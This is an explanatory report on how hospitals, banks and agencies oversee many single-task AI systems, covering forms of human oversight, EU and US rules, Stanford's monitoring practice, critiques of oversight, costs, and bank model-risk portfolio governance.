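# Overseeing many single-task AI systems in one organisation

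## What it means to run many single-task AI systems

A single-task AI system, or narrow AI system, is one that an organisation uses for one defined task, such as flagging strokes on head scans or scoring loan applications. A system counts as single-task because of how it is used, whatever technology it runs on. A hospital that sets up a large language model only to draft discharge letters is using it as a single-task system, even though the model can also write poetry and computer code. Some single-task systems, called task-specific agents, also take actions in other software. For example, a scheduling agent books a clinic slot and texts the patient, where a scheduling model would only suggest the slot.

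Hospitals, banks, public agencies, armed forces and companies now run many single-task AI systems at once. Each system can go wrong in its own way and place, and people have to oversee each one as well as the whole set.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, calls the organisation that uses a system its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A hospital that builds a tool for its own wards is both. *Article 3*, the European Commission's page of the Act's definitions, includes the context and conditions of use in a system's intended purpose, but only as the provider describes them in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. But the context of use that matters to a patient is the actual people, data, workflow and purpose around the system on a particular ward.

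Every designer has to make assumptions about the conditions in which a product will be used, and the actual conditions can differ. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives the example of carmakers, who do not build every car for arctic cold. An AI system has similar limits, but a ward can cross them without anyone noticing, for instance when the laboratory changes a test. Such a change in the incoming data, or in how the data relate to outcomes, is called drift when it can make a system less accurate.

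### Approving, watching and reviewing

Human oversight means people watching a system in use, with the knowledge, time and authority to correct or stop it. An overseer is a person assigned to do this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation has to set up oversight deliberately, by naming the overseers, training them and giving them a place in its structure. Authority is easy to leave out. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power over how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

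People can relate to a running system in several ways, which the usual terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" do little to distinguish. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead use a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. A person is a gate (in the loop) if no output takes effect until they approve it, and a switch (on the loop) if outputs take effect by default but they can stop or change them. The difference can look small. On a well-known scale of automation levels, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. If the human is away, the level 5 system doesn't act, while the level 6 system goes ahead once the time runs out.

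Another form of oversight is reviewing the record later. People read logs or audits every day or week and adjust the system's future behaviour, but the decisions in the log have already taken effect. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a working case in which tutors read records of students' chats with an AI and give structured feedback on its answers. A delay alone does not put a review in this category. If a hospital holds back a batch of outputs until someone has reviewed them, Baum and Laux count that as live watching with a delay, though a check that every batch must pass looks much like a gate. They also recognise limits that people set in advance. A driver cannot react in time to overrule automatic emergency braking, but someone can adjust its sensitivity and revise the setting after seeing how the car behaves.

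*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest form of oversight, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Live monitoring depends on a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. Reviewing overall performance works for large volumes, but people learn about harm to individuals late. The paper recommends combining the three according to the stakes, with approval required only for decisions above a certain value or those affecting vulnerable people.

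Baum and Laux go further and argue that approving outputs is not in itself oversight. In their view, someone who must click "approve" before anything happens is part of the process, and becomes an overseer only if they are prepared and in a position to monitor it and step in. Their paper offers definitions but no measurements, so it cannot show how often people approve outputs without properly reviewing them. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications of large language models, finds repeated warnings in the literature that reviewers start to approve outputs as a formality when they have too much to read or when the text is fluent enough. It adds that independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have mostly used simulated conditions.

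Agents are the hardest systems to oversee through approval. An agent that plans and acts across a long task takes too many steps for a person to approve each one, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Agents do ask their users for approval at some points, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this blurs the line between user and overseer. Laux, speaking on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, described people moving from "in" to "on" the loop as systems begin to act on their own recommendations.

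### How the number grows

A hospital can end up with 40 AI systems without anyone deciding that it should, because departments buy their own. Radiology might buy a tool for scans and finance one for bills, and each purchase makes sense to the people who make it. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a survey of American hospitals that about half of those invited had answered. In 2024, 71 percent used predictive AI (software that classifies patients or gives them a risk score) through their electronic health record, up from 66 percent a year before. Of the hospitals using it in 2024, 80 percent had models from the supplier of their record software, 52 percent had models from other companies and 50 percent had built their own. These shares add up to 182 percent, so the average hospital in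 this group used nearly two of the three sources. Use grew fastest in office work. The share of users applying predictive AI to billing rose from 36 to 61 percent in a year, and the share applying it to scheduling rose from 51 to 67 percent.

Suppliers also add systems by switching on AI features in software the organisation already runs. In the same survey, 90 percent of hospitals with the market-leading record software used predictive AI, compared with 50 percent of hospitals with other record software. Hospital size may explain some of that gap, since large hospitals were far more likely than small ones to use predictive AI and the comparison does not adjust for size. Generative AI has arrived the same way. The medical journal JUCM reports on a separate national survey in which 31.5 percent of American hospitals used generative AI within their record software in 2024, and another 24.7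 percent planned to within a year. Hospitals that already had predictive AI in that software were 26 percentage points more likely to be using generative AI there or planning to within a year.

Staff can add a system without buying anything. An administrator with access to a general model can describe a job in ordinary English and have a task-specific agent sorting referral letters the same afternoon. The survey behind Chang and colleagues' figures would not count this agent, because the questions covered predictive models in the record software and the chief information officer, who may never have heard of the agent, typically answered them.

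### A hospital with 40 systems

A hypothetical hospital runs 40 single-task AI systems and sorts them into risk tiers, which set how much review each system gets according to the harm it could do. Four systems are high-risk, 12 are medium and 24 are low. The low tier includes a tool that drafts minutes and another that sorts supplier invoices. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) likewise recommends formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high, and lighter methods where it is low.

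The sepsis alert is in the high tier. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a delay of hours matters. The software scores every inpatient from vital signs and laboratory results, and alerts the ward's nurses and doctors when a score passes a threshold. It raises false alarms for patients whose fever and fast pulse come from recent surgery. It also misses sepsis in patients whose blood tests nobody has ordered, because it treats an absent result much like a normal one.

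The scan-triage tool, also high-risk, analyses head CT scans for bleeding. Gaube and colleagues use a similar tool as a worked example. Their tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and radiologists or emergency clinicians review what it flags. The invented hospital's tool also reorders the reading list, moving scans with a probable bleed to the top. A missed bleed therefore waits in the ordinary queue, and a false flag moves other patients down the list. The tool can become less accurate when the hospital replaces a scanner and the images change slightly.

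Bed managers start their day with the bed-demand forecast, a medium-risk system. It uses past admissions, planned operations and arrivals in the emergency department to predict how full each ward will be over the coming week. The forecast relies on the coming week resembling earlier ones, so it underestimates demand when influenza comes early or a neighbouring hospital closes a ward. A bad forecast can lead to cancelled operations and patients waiting on trolleys, though no diagnosis depends on it.

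One system can need several forms of oversight. In scan triage, the radiologist is a gate for the diagnosis, because there is no diagnosis until she makes it. She is at most a switch for the order of the list, because the software changes it by default. A senior radiologist who audits last month's flags is reviewing the record. Gaube and colleagues would add people who look for drift across many cases, and a compliance officer who can require retraining. These extra layers matter because the person nearest to a system is often also its user. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has worked so long with an early-warning system in intensive care that she has absorbed its way of assessing risk. She still has the authority to override the system, but her judgement is less independent of it.

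### What many systems add to the problem of one

A hospital with a single system could arrange all of this with some care, but a hospital with 40 first needs someone to find them. The sepsis alert has a contract and a project team, while the referral-letter agent has neither, and the administrator who made it may have changed jobs.

The organisation has to track different changes for each system. A new scanner can affect the triage tool, a change of laboratory method can affect the sepsis alert, and a ward closure at a neighbouring hospital can affect the forecast. Different people hear about these changes in different meetings, and they may not know that any AI system is affected.

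Each additional system adds records to review and alerts to answer. If each system needed just one hour of record review a week, 40 would fill a full-time post before anyone had investigated an error or answered an alert. Among the hospitals in Chang and colleagues' data that used predictive AI, 58 percent said they evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after putting them into use, and 20 percent said they did so for only some or a few. In 74 percent of these hospitals, more than one body was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Sharing the work may catch more errors, but when Gaube and colleagues documented the oversight of a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

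When an organisation runs more than one AI system, the systems can affect each other. Suppose a hospital's bed-demand forecast takes the number of open sepsis alerts as an input. The laboratory changes a test, the number of alerts rises, the forecast rises with it, and schedulers cancel operations to free intensive-care beds that nobody will need. Neither monitoring team sees the whole problem, because one notices only a few more false alarms and the other only a busy week. Forty systems make 780 possible pairs, and a forty-first would add 40 more. Most pairs will never interact, but somebody has to establish which ones do. The AI Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", as given on the European Commission page, includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems.

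### Four views on how to oversee them

Some people argue that every system should have its own human overseer who knows the ward or office where it runs. They hold that reliability depends so much on context that a person further away cannot tell a good output from a bad one.

Another view is that the hospital must govern its systems as one portfolio, with an inventory that lists each system's owner, purpose and status. The concern is aggregate risk, the risk of the whole portfolio, including risks that arise from shared data, shared assumptions and interactions between systems.

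A third view is that software should monitor the systems and alert people when a measurement leaves its expected range. Its supporters argue that software can check every output from every system, which would take more sustained attention than people can give to dozens of systems.

The remaining view is that an organisation should run fewer systems, by refusing some proposals and merging or retiring existing systems. Each system the hospital runs needs an overseer and may interact with others.

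The four arrangements can be combined. The invented hospital could name an overseer for each of its four high-risk systems, put monitoring software on the 12 medium-risk ones, keep one inventory of all 40, and retire any low-risk tool that has fallen out of use. The dispute is over which arrangement should get the next hour of staff time and which the hospital should rely on when the others fail.

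## The view that every system needs its own human overseer

The main argument for giving every AI system its own overseer is that a system can be accurate on average but wrong on one ward, and the people who work there are best placed to notice. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), five radiology societies warn users to expect a fixed model to become less accurate over time because of drift at their own site, and call for every institution that uses AI to set up its own continuing oversight. Suppliers seldom provide this oversight. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 percent of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

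Good results in one department are weak evidence of good results in another. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes two small trials in which staff at Stanford Health Care, a California hospital group, connected large language models to patient records. In an ear, nose and throat clinic, the software summarised the histories of 29 patients before their visits, and two-thirds of the summaries were usable. In the other trial, it drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses, and only one in eight was usable. The tasks differed and the samples were tiny, so the exact size of the gap is not informative. Still, nobody could have predicted the second result from the first, and it took nurses to find it.

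Even the meaning of a good score depends on the setting. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a model that predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. It passed the usual statistical test, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk did not come back. If only one or two of ten flagged patients return, the care team soon learns to ignore the flags. Stanford has a screen for infections after surgery with a target of reviewers confirming just 10 percent of its flags. This target is deliberately low because the screen is meant to flag cases broadly and have a trained reviewer check them. A person who saw only the two hit rates could not tell that the first tool was failing and the second was working as planned.

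Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* that people can evaluate a tool in its workflow only where they use it.

The other half of the case concerns accountability. If checking a system is nobody's job, people check it when they happen to remember. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a study based on interviews with people who work with AI in hospitals, found that most institutions monitored their models by ad hoc methods. A chief medical informatics officer recalled that nobody had monitored anything about five years earlier, and that the first rule colleagues adopted was to check each tool once a year.

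A yearly check can mislead. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model that scored about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 during those weeks, so a single check could have made the model look better or worse than it was.

Before a proposed system goes live, Stanford names a representative of the clinical service that will use it, someone responsible for the budget, and someone responsible for the computing, according to *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024). IHI reports that at other organisations a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional share responsibility for each model. A system's "own overseer" is therefore often three people. Together they have more knowledge, but sharing the role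 brings back the risk that each will leave a problem to the others, so someone still has to make the final decision.

### What the rules require

The European Union has written much of this view into law, although the duties do not apply yet. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, and interpret the output correctly. She must also be able to ignore, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. She should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

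Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system, such as a hospital, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. The provider must separately monitor its product on the market under Article 72. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* advises the deployer and provider to set out in their contract who monitors what, including who tracks how often physicians override the software.

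Neither article requires a separate overseer for each system. As worded, they would let a hospital assign ten systems to one person, provided she had the competence, authority and support to oversee all ten. The Act requires more than one person only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must then confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The law therefore supports the claim that oversight needs qualified people with real power, but it does not specify how many systems each person may oversee.

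These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. The Act as passed in 2024 put most AI medical devices in the second group. The Act therefore does not yet require a European hospital to name an overseer for its scan-triage tool, though another rule may.

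American federal agencies have had a nearer deadline, set by Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test a system before use, assess its impact, keep monitoring it, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight with a fail-safe where practicable. They must also give people affected by a decision a way to appeal. An agency has to stop using a system that falls short, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum applies to hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs but not to private hospitals.

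Joint Service Publication 936 is a directive that applies within the British Ministry of Defence and armed forces. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, quotes version 1.1, of November 2024, as calling for "appropriate human oversight". The article compares this with the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and with NATO's requirement of clear human responsibility. All three make a person responsible without specifying how much time or information that person needs.

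The Cove's article describes a scenario in which a named person is responsible for a decision but can hardly be said to oversee it. An ally's software recommends a target in the middle of the night. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander did not build the system, has never met the people who assembled the intelligence, and has no procedure to follow.

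### How Stanford monitors a running system

Stanford Health Care bases its monitoring on what staff will do when a system goes wrong. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) describes the method. For each system, staff write a plan that specifies which measurements to take, when to review them, who must act when they change, and what that person should do.

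The plan covers three kinds of failure. System integrity monitoring checks whether the software runs and whether a change elsewhere in the hospital's computing has broken it. Performance monitoring checks whether its outputs stay accurate as medical practice and patient data change. Impact monitoring checks whether patients or clinicians benefit. A system can pass the first two checks and fail the third, for example when it correctly flags patients whom nobody then treats.

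OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the framework and so a weaker source, assigns responsibility for integrity to engineers, for performance to data scientists and clinical informatics staff, and for impact to business analysts and the department that owns the system. It gives monthly, quarterly and yearly reviews as examples, and reports that 12 systems have their own plans. After a review, the hospital can decide through its AI governance process to retrain, reconfigure or retire a system.

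Stanford's hospice screen, for example, uses a language model to read the records of patients in the hospital and flag those who may be suitable for hospice care, which aims at comfort near the end of life. Before a tool like this goes live, staff build a reference set. For each patient, they keep an identifier, the part of the record that the model will read, the instructions to the model, and the answer that clinicians settled on.

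Once the screen is running, its software logs delays and error codes, and staff count how many records it has processed and how many attempts have failed. They occasionally extract the records of some reference patients again and compare them with the originals. A difference can mean that the data connection has broken or that a department has changed how it writes its notes. Either problem could cause the model to produce fluent answers from incomplete records without any error message.

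Clinicians help monitor performance by saying whether they agree with the flags they receive. Shah and colleagues report that 81 percent of this feedback was positive. The answers go back into the reference set, and staff rerun the whole set whenever a supplier updates or withdraws the underlying language model. They can then decide whether to accept the new version or switch to another model.

The impact figure is much lower. Of the flagged patients whom clinicians confirmed as suitable, 20 percent were then referred for inpatient hospice care. Censinet's *How to Monitor AI Model Performance in Healthcare*, a guide from a company that sells risk-management software, adds that clinicians can answer a flag with "Reach out to team" or "Not relevant". If too many choose "Not relevant", staff adjust or retire the tool. According to OwnYourAI's summary, the hospital expanded the screen beyond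 its pilot after a review of all three kinds of measurement.

Someone who knows the ward has to interpret these numbers. Feedback counts as positive when a clinician agrees that a patient may be, or may become, suitable for hospice, which is a generous standard. The feedback covers only flagged patients, so it can't show how many suitable patients the screen missed. The 20 percent could mean that families declined, that physicians thought it too early, or that there was nowhere to send people, and an engineer looking at a dashboard could not tell which. Shah and colleagues found the tool's effect hard to quantify partly because Stanford has no dedicated hospice unit.

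The follow-up sometimes has nothing to do with the model. Stanford also has a tool that looks for undiagnosed peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. It went live on 15 May 2025. *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025) explains that the model picks out a patient, the patient answers questions about symptoms, and the primary care physician is notified and may refer the patient to a vascular clinic, which measures blood flow. The process can fail at any of these steps. According to OwnYourAI, an impact review found that some process measures had missed their thresholds, so staff changed the workflow, and more patients then had the diagnostic work-up. A data scientist who looked only at the model's accuracy might have spent months improving the model instead of changing the workflow.

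Stanford's practice supports part of the case for separate overseers. Downtime and failed connections look much the same in every system, so one group of engineers can watch for them across all 12. People in the department need to judge whether a flag was sensible and explain why nobody acted on it. But Stanford has no performance figure for its tool for finding patients who could move to a unit for less acute cases, because the tool went into use before staff consistently collected feedback.

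### The objection that oversight gives false assurance

The critics accept that errors are local, but they doubt that a person assigned to catch them will do so. They think a rule that assumes the person will can make matters worse.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. He also concluded, more damagingly, that a human overseer makes a doubtful algorithm look acceptable, so an agency adopts something it might otherwise have rejected, and when harm follows, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer. Green reviewed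 policies and other people's experiments but did not measure oversight in the agencies themselves, so his argument is stronger on the policies' assumptions than on how often the policies fail.

Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI. They asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some received advice from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and their oversight did not prevent the generic one's advice from leading to discrimination. Those advised by the fair AI showed less gender bias in their choices, though their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews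 afterwards, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

The experiment is strong evidence against relying on the person who handles individual cases to make a biased system fair. Discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, and a loan officer who sees one applicant at a time may have no way to detect it. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues leave checks for fairness between groups to the overseers who look across many cases. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether someone handling a single case can spot a wrong answer in it. A radiologist, for example, can see on the scan an obvious bleed that the software has missed.

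Stanford's records suggest that people can let single errors pass too. Besides its fixed tools, Stanford has a chat program that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. Shah and colleagues used automated checking to estimate that its summaries contained an average of 2.33 unsupported claims each, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Yet only about 5 percent of users gave any feedback, and nearly 73 percent of the feedback on summaries of patients' histories was positive. Some clinicians may have corrected mistakes without telling anyone, and some mistakes may have been trivial, but an organisation still could not count positive feedback as proof of oversight.

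Gaube and colleagues call the worst outcome an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They also cite studies in which overseers made the system's results worse by introducing their own errors and biases.

### Training, authority and proof

The simplest reply from people who favour separate overseers is that organisations should train them properly. In a survey that Shah and colleagues cite, 94 percent of responding physicians thought training necessary for the safe use of language models. Stanford requires a training video before anyone can use its chat program, and 99 of 114 respondents said it had prepared them, but the survey did not measure whether they caught errors. The Joint Research Centre's participants were already professionals in hiring or lending, so knowing the job was evidently not enough. Useful training would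 have to cover how the particular system fails. Overseers of the invented hospital's sepsis alert, for example, would need to learn that it handles a missing blood test much like a normal one.

Authority matters as much, because an overseer who has to wait a month for a committee cannot stop a problem in time. Censinet's guide quotes a practical test of whether anyone can say who is able to switch the tool off within five minutes. The guide would let the system's owner and the clinical safety lead disable a tool without waiting for committee approval. Before the tool returned to use, staff would have to fix the cause and run the tool in the background, and the clinical owner would have to agree. The Cove's article proposes a second authorising officer for strikes above a set level of risk, and reminds commanders that they can refuse. Neither source tests whether people use such powers under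 pressure.

The best reply takes up Green's own remedy. He argues that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. The organisation then has to show in advance, rather than assume, that the overseer it names will catch enough of the errors that matter with the screen and workload they are given.

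The standard for successful oversight depends on the job. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight. At the least demanding level, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. At the next, the person detects wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. At the most demanding level, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. A hospital could meet the first standard for its bed-demand forecast by checking that managers can plan a week without it, but scan triage needs at least the second.

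Stanford already has a procedure that could supply some of the proof. Callahan and colleagues describe a "silent" deployment, in which a model runs on real patients but staff see none of its outputs. This shows whether the data and predictions match expectations, but it can't test the overseer. In the "loud" deployment that follows, staff see the outputs and act on them, sometimes in a randomised trial, and researchers measure both patient outcomes and staff behaviour. To test oversight itself, a hospital would also need to know which outputs were wrong, perhaps by having radiologists rehearse on old scans whose true diagnosis is certain. The procedure does not always lead to a clear answer. When Stanford's team assessed a model for detecting sepsis that patients develop in hospital, it noted that nobody had tried the model in a clinical setting and that it was unclear what "safety testing"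 would mean for it.

### What it costs to oversee one system

Published measurements of the staff hours needed to oversee one running system are hard to find. The available figures measure money or elapsed time, and most cover the work before a system goes live. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to integrate a single model into a workflow, which is mainly a start-up cost.

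They also report that Stanford's assessment team has enough staff to finish one stage of one system's assessment a month. The three stages cover whether to use a system, how to deploy it and how to monitor its effects. The team works on two stages at a time, and each takes about two months. At that rate, it can take four systems a year through all three stages. If the invented hospital had a team of the same size and wanted only the monitoring stage for its 40 existing systems, the work would take 40 months, and by then some of the first monitoring plans would be out of date.

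The continuing work that follows can cancel a tool's benefit if the organisation designs that work badly. Stanford's transfer tool saves staff from reading about 120 charts a day, or roughly four hours of work, and an overseer who read every chart again would use up the whole saving. Shah and colleagues estimate that the hospice screen saves 6,570 hours a year, or 18 hours a day. If that estimate is right, a clinician could spend an hour a day checking the screen and the hospital would still save 17 hours a day.

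People cost far more than computing. The language models for Stanford's chat program cost about $1,500 a month. That would pay for twelve and a half hours of review at $120 an hour, the rate Shah and colleagues use for a physician's time.

Much of the work of overseeing a system stays the same however many patients it serves. Someone has to build the reference set, learn how the tool fails and attend the reviews, whether it screens 50 people a year or 50,000. Stanford's leaders did not advance a tool for spotting a type of heart attack in the emergency department, because the cost was high for the roughly 150 patients a year it would have affected. A small hospital faces this problem with nearly every system it considers.

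Small organisations also have fewer resources. IHI reports that most health systems do not yet have the staff or money to monitor their AI comprehensively, and Keyes and colleagues name effort and cost as obstacles to using their framework where resources are limited. IHI suggests that even a hospital with few resources should at least set a monitoring schedule, specify which measurements it wants and in what form, and fix thresholds that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep the tool. A hospital without a data scientist can get help from a university or a consultant, though an outsider will know less about the wards.

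Another way to save staff time is to monitor only some systems individually. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes that organisations monitor the capabilities that many tools share, and predicts that only a minority of models will be risky enough to need their own monitoring. The invented hospital could begin with its four high-risk systems. At half a day a week for each overseer, these would take 16 hours a week in total, which a hospital could probably find within existing jobs. The same allowance for all 40 systems would take 160 hours a week, or four full-time posts, and a small hospital would have to take most of those hours from patient care.

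## The view that the systems must be governed as one portfolio

If all 40 systems get the same half-day of oversight a week, a tool that drafts minutes gets as much attention as one that looks for sepsis. Supporters of portfolio governance think this wastes most of the overseers' time, and that no ward overseer can fix it because each sees only her own system. They would give a central body, usually a committee with a small staff, a list of every system and the power to decide how closely to check each one.

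They also argue that people who review systems one by one miss weaknesses that several systems share. Suppose a bank uses one model to score loan applications, another to estimate losses on existing loans and a third to decide how much money to hold in reserve, and all three rely on the same unemployment forecast. Each model has its own overseer, who tests it and finds that it works as designed. If the forecast is too optimistic, the bank lends too freely, expects too few losses and holds too little in reserve, all at once. Any of the overseers might have doubted the forecast, but only someone comparing the three models would know how much depended on it. How often AI systems fail together like this is an empirical question, but a bank can't answer it for its own models without comparing them.

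People who use a model gain knowledge of it, but they can also be poor critics of it because they have a stake in leaving it alone. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, warns that users are less likely to question a result that favours them and tend to look only at the parts of a model that affect their own results or pay. A lending team with a sales target, for example, has little reason to question a model that approves too many loans. Users may also believe that a model is safe because its decisions have turned out well so far.

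### How bank regulators developed the idea

The OCC's 2000 guidance on model risk concentrated on validation, which means testing whether a model works as intended. The 2011 guidance, usually called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve reference number, extended this to everything from a model's design to the board's duties. It defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition covers an AI system that scores loan applications as well as an old-fashioned formula.

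Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs. A sound model can therefore carry high risk if a bank applies it to customers or markets it was not designed for. The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to consider this risk for each model and in aggregate. Aggregate risk depends on how models interact and rely on each other, on the assumptions, data and methods they share, and on anything else that could disrupt several of them at once. The regulators also wanted banks to test how one model's results affect other models that use them as inputs.

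Their guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who can get a model changed. These critics need an incentive to find faults, the competence to find them and enough influence to make others act. For example, someone whose bonus depends on a model lacks the incentive to find fault with it, and a junior analyst whom colleagues ignore doesn't have enough influence to get it changed.

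The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, set similar expectations in Britain from May 2024. The Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, applies SS1/23 to those with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The PRA says aggregate risk rises as related models become more numerous and their data sources more connected. A bank's board has to decide how much model risk it will accept and of what types, and a senior manager is accountable for the whole arrangement, so someone oversees the portfolio as a whole. These expectations remain in place. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) changed only one paragraph of SS1/23, on approval to use internal models.

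### From proposal to retirement

In a hypothetical British bank, the lending department proposes a model to score small-business loans. It states the model's purpose and names an owner, who will answer for how the bank develops and uses it. The bank adds the model to its inventory while developers are still working on it. Departments may keep their own lists, but the Prudential Regulation Authority also expects one for the whole firm, because it helps to show which models depend on each other, directly or through a third model. The American guidance of 2011 was more specific about which entries would reveal these dependencies. It suggested listing where a model's inputs come from, including any other models, and how the bank uses its outputs.

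The bank then assigns a tier based on materiality and complexity. Materiality combines size, such as the number of customers or the value of the loans, with the importance of the decisions the model informs. Complexity covers data quality and the choice of method. For newer techniques, it can also include how hard the model is to explain and whether it could be biased. A model that helps decide thousands of loans from unusual data would probably be in the top tier. Validators later reassess the tier independently. This is sensible because an owner who wants less scrutiny has a reason to seek a low tier.

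People who did not build the model and have no stake in its approval validate it before it goes into use. They examine its theory and data, vary the inputs to see whether small changes cause large swings in the output, and compare its forecasts with outcomes from a period whose data the developers did not use. If a supplier keeps its code secret, the Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to rely more on varying the inputs and on comparing the results with another model's. American and British regulators both expected these independent validators to be familiar with the business that uses the model.

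A committee or an individual authorised to approve models then decides whether the bank can use the model. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should keep a model with significant faults out of use, or allow it only under very tight limits, until someone fixes them. It should reject a model whose faults are too severe to fix. In the loan example, a limit might let lenders use the score in decisions on small loans but not large ones.

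Once the model is running, its owner, users and validators share the monitoring. They watch for results outside agreed thresholds and track overrides, which are cases where a loan officer goes against the score. The Federal Reserve and OCC said that a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the results, is often a sign that a model needs revision. A central team can therefore learn from loan officers it never meets, if they record what they overrode and why.

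Periodic reviews check whether the original validation still holds. SR 11-7 called for a review at least every year, while the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) lets the frequency depend on the model's tier. When the bank retires a model, its entry stays in the inventory. The PRA notes that the reasons for dropping a model can inform later models, and that the old model can serve as a comparison for its successor. If the entry also lists where the model's scores went, the bank can warn the owners of models about to lose an input.

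### The American revision of 2026

On 17 April 2026, American regulators withdrew SR 11-7 and replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew 1997 OCC guidance on credit-scoring models.

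The revised guidance is less demanding than SR 11-7 and is aimed at fewer banks. According to its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), SR 11-7 covered every bank that the two regulators supervised, with allowance for size. The revised guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It drops the yearly review, and the timing of checks now depends on the model. It also describes keeping an inventory as common industry practice, whereas SR 11-7 told banks to maintain one.

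The new guidance keeps the definition of aggregate risk almost word for word. The agencies attribute the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. One could read that as admitting that the older procedure was too heavy for many banks, but hardly as rejecting the portfolio idea. Neither version gives figures on whether banks that followed it had fewer failures, so both are better evidence of what experienced supervisors think sensible than of whether the approach works.

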